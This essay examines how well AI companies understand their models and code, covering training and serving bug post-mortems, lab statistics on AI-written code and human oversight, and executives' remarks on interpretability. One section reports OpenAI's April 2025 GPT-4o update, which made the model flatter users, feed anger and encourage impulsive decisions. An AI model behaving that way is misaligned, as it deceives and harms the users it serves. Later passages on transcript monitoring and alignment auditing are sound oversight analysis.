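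*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alarm went off because the derivatives looked abnormal. Specialists spent five days repeating experiments, switching options on and off and swapping kernels, without finding the cause. It was a race condition in the kernel that computes derivatives for the table of token vectors. With rare combinations of tokens, it corrupted a few rows of the table on one GPU. The next step read those rows and passed the error on, and by the time the loss had visibly changed, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers. At the step where the faulty run first departed from a correct one, the two losses differed by about 0.00001, on a value above 4.

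OpGuard, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built for such cases, compares a suspect run with a reference run. It computes short fingerprints of the numbers at the edges of operations that every version of the model must perform, such as an attention block. It then compares the two sequences of fingerprints from the start to find the first one that doesn't match exactly, which is where engineers begin looking for the bug. Engineers first have to remove harmless differences between the runs, for example by fixing the random seeds and the order of the data. The tool has helped ByteDance diagnose 20 bugs in production, 11 of them long-standing and difficult, and Zhou and colleagues report that it cut diagnosis time from days to minutes.

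If a better instrument can cut days of expert work to minutes, the code was not beyond human understanding. This supports the view that software is opaque largely because of how people engineer it. However, the method needs a reference run without the fault. Two runs that both gave every GPU the same seed would match, so comparing them would not reveal the fault.

### Three faults in serving Claude

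A model's weights stay the same once it is in service, but faults in the surrounding software can make its answers worse. In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that quality had dropped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some people were affected much more than others. About 30% of the users of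 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September.

On 25 August, Anthropic engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer. Anthropic found the fault and undid the change on 2 September.

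The last fault was in the compiler for Google's chips. The program picks each next token from only the most probable ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had found that it sometimes dropped the most probable token, even on a setting where it should always pick that one. They added a workaround and later learned the cause. The model computed its probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler carried out some operations with 32 bits because that was faster on the chip, so two operations could give different results for which token was most probable.

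In late August 2025 (the post-mortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic released code that fixed the mismatch, and the engineers removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug affecting approximate top-k, the method the program used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method can make mistakes about the least probable of the tokens it keeps, which hardly matters. But with certain batch sizes and model configurations, its results were sometimes completely wrong and could leave out the most probable token.

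This bug was very hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually had a small program that reproduced the error on a TPU but gave the right answer on an ordinary processor, and they shared it with the compiler's engineers. They also found that the exact method was no longer much slower than the approximate one, and switched to it. They confirmed the bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, and undid the change for another, Opus 3, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. They could never reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

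Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened an investigation in late August and had identified the causes by 12 September. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an early notice that attributed 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4.1 to a software rollout. Willison also points out that complaints about declining quality often prove unfounded, which makes the true ones easier to discount.

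### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, engineers tried the model by hand, and a small group got the new version first. These checks missed the faults, partly for a statistical reason. If a model averages 80% on a 1,000-question test, chance alone typically moves its score by a bit more than one percentage point in either direction. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if it makes every affected answer wrong. These faults often lowered it by less, because Claude tends to recover from an isolated mistake.

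Some of the tests also bypassed the routing between users and servers, so they couldn't detect errors in it. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. Because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints together looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected the increase with that day's change in traffic.

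### Two faults that looked like one

OpenAI's engineers were similarly confused in 2026 by repeated crashes in a service that ChatGPT uses to search for data. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) reports that a function would finish normally and then jump to an address that contained no code, which seemed impossible. The engineers studied a few crashes in great detail. They ruled out bad hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions, and exception handling, C++'s way of breaking off a failed operation, because some of the crashes didn't involve it.

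Both conclusions were wrong because there were two faults, and the crashes from each seemed to rule out the correct explanation of the other. The engineers discovered this after they had ChatGPT write a script to classify every crash from the previous year. One group of crashes came from a single machine whose processor made errors. The other came from a race condition that had gone unnoticed for more than 18 years in a widely used open-source library. To cause a crash, a signal from the operating system had to arrive in a window of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds during an exception. Signals came about every 10⁻² seconds of processor time, so each exception had about a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a crash. But an overloaded machine could produce 10⁴ exceptions a second, enough for one crash every 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours.

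Bronson and his colleagues could explain the race down to the individual instruction, but they never reproduced the hardware fault, even after several weeks of stress tests. Those crashes stopped when they took the machine out of service.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had another episode of overlapping faults in spring 2026. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. That April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced the complaints to three separate changes.

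One was Anthropic's deliberate choice on 4 March to lower the model's default amount of reasoning so that it would respond faster. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April after users objected. Another was an ordinary bug that began on 26 March. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but it kept deleting it at every later turn. The agent was left with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it repeat itself and forget things.

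The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April. As part of the investigation, they had two Claude models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the other code needed to understand the change, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

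The remaining change was an English instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April to the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's own. It told the model to keep what it wrote between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance with the new line in place. They removed that line on 20 April. Engineers could identify the line by deleting it, but no one could tell its effect from the wording, because the effect depended on how the trained models responded.

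### An update that flattered its users

In the GPT-4o case, there was no such line to delete. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

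OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for instance for correctness, helpfulness and safety, and gives each signal a weight. Roughly, the score is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a signal and each w its weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. But the update also included other changes, such as ones to memory and to how fresh the data was, and OpenAI commits itself only to the view that each "may have played a part". Each had looked beneficial on its own.

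Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compares this account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The comparison fits the account's timeline better than its explanation of the cause. Anthropic's engineers could show that a specific routine returned the wrong tokens. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but to confirm it, the company would have to retrain the model with different changes left out. Five changes allow 32 combinations, each needing its own training run. The results would also show only which changes led to the flattery, not what had changed in the weights.

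OpenAI's tests failed for a different reason from Anthropic's. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy, and the ordinary evaluations looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model. OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval is a poor check for flattery because flattery can raise it, and the new reward signal had trained the model to increase something close to user approval.

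OpenAI fixed this fault within about five days of starting the release. Anthropic took much longer to fix its routing error, even though it understood the cause far better. OpenAI could move quickly because it had kept the old weights and could restore them. Restoring old weights also removes whatever the update had improved.

### Which faults companies publish

Engineers traced nearly every code fault in these cases to a particular line, setting or machine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody understands the code. They were much better at explaining a fault once they had narrowed it down than at noticing it or guessing where it was. They thought the true cause of one bug was the least likely one, trained on a trillion tokens before noticing a mistake in the seeds, and heard about failures from their customers. The GPT-4o update is less reassuring, because there they narrowed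 the cause only to a list of suspects.

The record also favours faults that someone solved, because a company can't write a full post-mortem until it has found the cause. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that published research shows only what worked and leaves out the loss spikes and late-night debugging. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on another family of language models, notes that complete logbooks like the one for OPT-175B are rare. Few people write about bugs they fixed quickly, which biases the record somewhat in the other direction.

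Other faults reach the public only as rumours. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, Dwarkesh repeats a story that GPT-4's original training went badly at first because the GPUs added up their results in a 16-bit format. The arithmetic is broadly right. That format cannot represent odd numbers above 2,048, so a program that adds 1 ten thousand times gets stuck at 2,048 because each further 1 is lost to rounding. Dwarkesh gives the sticking point as 1,024. But he introduces the story with "apparently", and without an account from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether it happened that way or how long the fault took to find.

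Meta's table of 419 stops avoids much of this bias because it counts every unexpected stop in a fixed period, whether or not anyone found the cause. But it includes only faults that stopped the run, so a mistake like the one in SmolLM3's seeds would not have appeared in it.

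## What the laboratories measure about their own work

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published figures on their day-to-day work, including how much of their code AI writes and how often people have to step in. These figures show that people now write a small share of the code, but it is much harder to tell how much of the code they read.

### Who writes the code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase as of May. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

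The 80% is Claude's share of the lines merged to production, and it is probably too low. Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other programs, not from people. Earlier estimates of 90% or more by the company's leaders included scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Since Claude wrote at least 80% of that code, its share was at least 6.4 times everything an engineer used to merge. Most of Claude's code therefore added to what people used to write rather than replacing it. Some of it was work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic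 notes that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar code in their heads.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks even that was somewhat high. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has modelled how faster coding affects a researcher's total output. If coding used to take a share β of working time and is now g times faster, output grows by a factor of

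U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as deciding what to try. Suppose coding took half the time and is now eight times faster. If extra code can't replace other work at all (σ = 0), output grows 1.8 times. If it can do so easily (σ = 2), output grows 4.5 times. METR doesn't know which case fits AI research, so it tests a range.

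Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that lines of code grow faster than results. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites estimates by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that AI increases lines of code more than tenfold but has a far smaller effect on software releases. OpenAI published charts of its own work in November. A forum user, Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026), read them as showing about eight times as much code per contributor but almost no growth in experiments per researcher.

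### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human day. The total includes agents that other agents started, and it counts running time whether or not an agent makes progress.

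OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the ones where people most need to understand what an agent did.

Agents have since needed less help. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes a November report in which OpenAI estimates that agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share rose from 23% to 46%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded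 at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which serves finished models.

Anthropic's best-known success rate is for Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 35%, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person.

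A correction is evidence that someone was following the work closely enough to object. Without one, the engineer may have read everything and found nothing wrong, or may have read very little. As success rates rise and corrections become rarer, it becomes harder to tell whether anyone is following the work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is more cautious. It found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. But human involvement can range from rewriting half of a change to giving the agent one sentence of direction.

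### Asking the agent instead of a colleague

Both Anthropic and OpenAI report that agents have become good at troubleshooting, which took experts so much time in the previous section's cases. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

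The engineer got a fix and a cause that anyone could check by switching the flag on and off. Anthropic's account doesn't explain why that flag crashed the jobs after the upgrade. Someone who had spent three days on the problem might have found out, and would probably have learned other things about the system.

Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

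OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, and researchers probably do get unstuck sooner. But office hours also let the infrastructure's maintainers see what confused its users, and let researchers learn who knew which part. A large team's collective knowledge depends on people being able to find the right colleague, and researchers now get less practice at that. The figures on attendance and posts can't show whether anyone's knowledge has suffered.

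### Who chooses the work

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work, using categories from the research group Epoch AI. All types grew between January and August 2026, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That small share fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but it is weak evidence because planning takes few words. An agent might write thousands of lines to carry out an experiment, then recommend dropping it in one sentence.

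Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that April, 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither figure measures how well a model would direct a whole project.

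In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment.

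Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights tasks by the human working time they take. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

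Companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. Anthropic defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says it hasn't reached that point. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Under that looser definition, his remark is more consistent with Google's October finding that people remained involved, though it still gives AI more credit than Google's report did.

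### One eighth of the attention

If engineers merge eight times as many lines of code but spend the same time reading new code, each line gets one eighth of the reading time on average. An engineer who used to read 200 new lines in an hour spent 18 seconds on each. With 1,600 lines, the same hour allows just over two seconds a line. The engineer could instead read 200 lines as carefully as before and leave 1,400 unread, or spend eight hours reading all 1,600 with the same care.

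Engineers who no longer type code have more time to read it, so reading time has probably increased. If they read for four times as long, each line gets half as much reading time as before. Some lines also need more attention than others. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, which suggests that many changes still wait for a person to review them.

With agents running for 24.8 hours per human workday, a researcher who did nothing but supervise them could spend about 19 minutes on each agent-hour. The Rundown AI reports that the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October, which leaves about ten and a half minutes per agent-hour.

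### Automated review and tests

At Anthropic, a Claude model works alongside human reviewers, checking proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. In a retrospective test, the company found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The checks in use at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the model raises, and engineers may start to ignore a tool that is often wrong.

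The result also may not apply to the code Anthropic merges today. The company says its engineers wrote the code in the test, but Claude now writes most new code, and a Claude reviewer might overlook the same problems as a Claude author. Even if the reviewer caught a third of the serious bugs, eight times as much code with the same number of such bugs per line would still leave 5.3 times as many as before. The added checks would have to catch seven out of eight to bring the number back to its old level. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it is now about as good as their own, so better code alone may not offset the larger volume.

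Tests need less human attention as the code grows, because an engineer can read a test once and a computer can then run it on every later change. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Engineers can confirm that the new code is fast and passes the checks without reading it, but someone might have to read it to find out whether it would still work in a situation the checks don't cover.

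Choosing the right checks can take expert knowledge. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases of ageing scientific software. Coding agents could update and speed up the programs, but much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results, because the agents couldn't judge whether the science was right.

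A colleague who reviews a change may catch a bug, and also learns that part of the code. Automated review and tests can catch bugs, but they don't give the team another person who knows the code. Better tools can partly make up for this when an engineer needs help, for example by explaining an unfamiliar file, though the engineer then has to judge whether the explanation is right.

### How much do people read?

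Neither *When AI builds itself* nor OpenAI's September report gives the share of merged lines that a person has read. Google comes a little closer. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers review it. But a developer can approve a change after reading every line or only glancing at the summary, so a count of approvals would not show how much of the code people had read.

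Anthropic publishes one figure for how much people read, but it covers transcripts of agents at work, not code. IT之家 reports that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends people the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. People may well see the most important transcripts, but only if the software ranks them correctly.

Output, spending and success rates can all rise while the people in charge understand less, and some Anthropic employees describe losing track of their own work. A company could test understanding more directly by picking merged code changes at random and asking the engineer responsible to predict what would happen if someone altered a given part. The engineers would have to answer without having just looked it up, and the company would have to compare their predictions about code they wrote with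 their predictions about code an agent wrote for them.

AI models also make many of the existing measurements. Claude made the judgements behind the 76% success rate and helped produce the 26% estimate, and OpenAI used a classifier to judge its agents' success. Epoch AI, an outside group, estimated the human effort behind more than 7,500 proposed code changes in OpenAI's Codex project by asking three models to read a description and a sample of each change. Models make it possible to measure work on this scale, but people then need to check the models' judgements against their own.

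The companies also choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so high usage figures are good advertising. Google's finding of no significant acceleration appears in a safety report, where acceleration would count as a risk. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the outside evaluator METR see internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would be well placed to find out how much of the code anyone reads.

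## What researchers and executives say they understand

The companies' figures don't show how much of the work people still follow, but some of the people involved have talked about it. Their remarks are easy to misread because someone who says that nobody understands AI is usually talking about the weights, and may understand the design and the code well.

### Executives on what models have learned

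In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He said that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

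Amodei narrowed the claim in a footnote to the essay. He wrote that people choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but poorly understand the mechanisms that emerge from them. His claim was therefore about the weights, not the design or the code.

Amodei set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a doctor using a brain scan to find a disease. Detecting a problem takes less understanding than explaining the whole model, since a scan might show that a model tends to lie without showing how it writes a sentence. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. He set the earlier goal for Anthropic because he thought extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027. It will be hard to tell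 whether Anthropic has met its goal, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Researchers can work out whether a tool has found most of them only in experiments where someone planted the problems.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar admission a year earlier. At a United Nations summit in May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic, asked him how GPT works. Altman replied, "We certainly have not solved interpretability," according to Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024). He admitted much less than the headline suggests, because interpretability concerns the model's weights and activations.

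Thompson asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that we don't understand people's brains neuron by neuron either, yet we know that people can follow rules and we can ask them to explain themselves. He was right that people often rely on things they can't explain, but asking works badly when the worry is deception. In another footnote, Amodei compares asking a model about itself to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

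In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Altman wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Those consequences depend on what people, companies and governments do with AI, so even someone who could explain every weight in Astra wouldn't know them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the line in an article about companies trying to understand their own models, where readers could easily mistake it for another admission that no one fully understands how the models work.

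### Brockman on code and design

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, talked more about engineering in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the Astra announcement. He kept coding for almost a decade after becoming chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, but has since learned to help a team without being "hands on keyboard". He thinks nearly every software engineer is making the same change and no longer needs to know exactly which library to use or where the semicolons go.

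When discussing what should count as artificial general intelligence, Brockman also called questions such as whether a system is a transformer, or whether its memory is in the weights, "details". His point was that the definition shouldn't depend on how a system works inside, which doesn't imply that he doesn't know the design. He declined to discuss Astra's architecture, so the interview gives little idea of how closely he follows it.

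His most informative story is about Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed with help from one of its own models. About a month before a deadline, the model had produced some optimisations that the team knew were correct. The engineers could spend the remaining time reading them or running the model to get more, and they chose to run it. When they read the changes afterwards, they found that many had been on their own list of things to try, although they would never have got to them.

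For that month the team used hardware designs that no one had read closely. The engineers had chosen to read them later, and understood them when they did. Brockman considers this acceptable because the team could verify the results, and had written the hardware design to make that possible. He also thinks it very important that people understand the systems they create and feel accountable for them. These two views are compatible if understanding a system means knowing what it must do and how the checks work, but not if it means knowing what each change does.

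OpenAI's staff had less success in predicting what would help Astra. Over the year they had painstakingly written instructions that showed models the right way to do things at the company. They learned by trying Astra that a number of these instructions made it perform worse. Brockman's explanation, which may be right, is that Astra generalises better and can find better approaches than the ones people had written down.

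Brockman doesn't see all opacity as a failure. He recalls reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and being struck by the idea of a machine that learns. A programmer has to understand a solution to write it down, and Brockman liked the idea of a machine that could understand solutions people could not. If that was the aim from the start, achieving it means people lose some understanding.

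### Researchers on auditing and lost understanding

Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which looks for ways a trained model's behaviour might differ from what its makers intended. In a November 2025 post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most models of the time "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Axios reports that in September 2026 he wrote that alignment auditing was starting to get really hard, and that researchers would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up.

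Hubinger's later remark means that people were finding it harder to tell whether models had become worse, not that the models had. It also suggests that Anthropic was still some way from its 2027 goal, since Hubinger, whose job is to test the company's models, listed interpretability-based methods among the things researchers would need. But a short post is weak evidence of how far.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is mainly about what happens when AI does AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers found participants through published papers, workshops and personal recommendations,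 so the sample wasn't random. Field alone sorted the answers into themes.

How well participants understood current models came up when interviewers asked what milestones would show that AI research was speeding up sharply, though they had no set question about it. Participant 6, a research scientist at a frontier company, named three milestones. One was that "we can't understand how the model works at all". Another was that models stop using a chain of thought, so people might still know how a model works but would have no readable reasoning to follow. The third was that a model achieves things in ways people can't grasp even with its best explanation, just as a ten-year-old couldn't understand how today's language models work.

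Participant 6 offered these milestones as warning signs for the future, which implies that this researcher thought people in 2025 still understood something about how models work. The comparison with a child also assumes that an adult can understand a language model, presumably in the sense of knowing its design. The milestones needn't arrive in order, since a company could train a model that writes out no reasoning while its researchers were getting better at reading the weights.

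In 17 of the 25 interviews, Field and colleagues found a fear that AI development would move faster than people's ability to understand or control it. This theme also includes regulators and other institutions falling behind, so it is unclear from this count how many interviewees were worried about understanding in particular.

### Engineers on code they didn't write

Engineers talk mostly about code, and they disagree about whether understanding less of it matters. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Most used Claude often, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it.

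Several described learning less about their own systems. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out not to matter to the problem, but that this reading is how an engineer learns how the system works. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so engineers learn less this way. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details instantly in conversation with colleagues, but now has to ask the AI.

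People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried far more about losing the ability to supervise Claude than about losing the ability to code alone. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a talented but inexperienced colleague, and that only someone with experience would have seen what was wrong with it. A senior engineer said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned the hard way what a good answer looks like, and that a beginner would need deliberate effort to reach that point. Some engineers occasionally do tasks themselves that they know Claude could do, to stay in practice.

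Others weren't worried. One said their skills were definitely fading but would come back if needed. Another objected that people only talk about "getting rusty" because they assume coding will go back to how it was. Several compared the change to the move to higher-level programming languages, which spared programmers from managing memory by hand. One pointed out that most engineers also stopped understanding memory in any depth.

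Supervisors most need old skills when something has just gone wrong. The engineer who expects those skills to return may well be right, given enough time, but relearning a system could take weeks.

Claude also helps people understand code. In the survey, 42% used it every day to explain code, and engineers said they could now work on parts of a system they would once have been afraid to touch. Many may therefore know a little about more of the codebase and less about their own part. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because code they hadn't written took more effort to understand.

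The survey covers work with the models of August 2025, before Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code. By May 2026, some employees sounded further removed from the code. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had not written any for about five months, though this doesn't show that they understood it less, since people can read code and direct how it is written without typing it. Another said that on some days everything works and they feel that nothing they do matters. On other days everything breaks, they don't understand why, and they realise that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

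That employee had lost track of their own work, which is a separate problem from not understanding what the weights compute. The remark comes from one person, and Anthropic selected it from internal discussions, so it can't show how common the experience is. A third employee missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help with a script, because each one had created "a little mutual awareness".

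### Partial knowledge

Some of this testimony sounds too dramatic. Engineers know the architecture and training process of their own models in detail, and gaps in the science don't make them ignorant. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares AI models to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail. A physicist can explain why snowflakes have six sides but can't predict the shape of a particular one.

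Engineers also understand training well enough to predict some of its results. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing.

This is a good answer to a headline like the Inquirer's, but a weaker one to Amodei, who already grants that people know the design and training method. A company can predict a model's loss accurately and still not know whether the model will flatter or deceive its users. The company has to answer for what that particular model does, so it needs to know more about the model than anyone needs to know about a particular snowflake.

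### Reasons to sound alarmed or assured

Executives can gain from admitting that they don't understand their models. The admission makes the models sound powerful, and it can support policies the executives already want. In his essay, Amodei argues for controls on exporting chips to China, which he had long favoured, and advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. He also says that Anthropic will try to make interpretability a commercial advantage. These interests don't make his claim about the weights false. Altman, who runs a rival company, conceded much the same thing when Thompson asked him, although it was awkward for him.

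They also have reason to sound confident, because customers and investors want products that work. After conceding the point about interpretability, Altman told Thompson that OpenAI's systems were generally considered safe and robust.

Both pressures affected the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Companies must disclose risks to investors in such filings. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 (28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 (about 15%) in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly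 and trying to sound like a normal company. The page count doesn't show how thoroughly the filing covers the worst risks.

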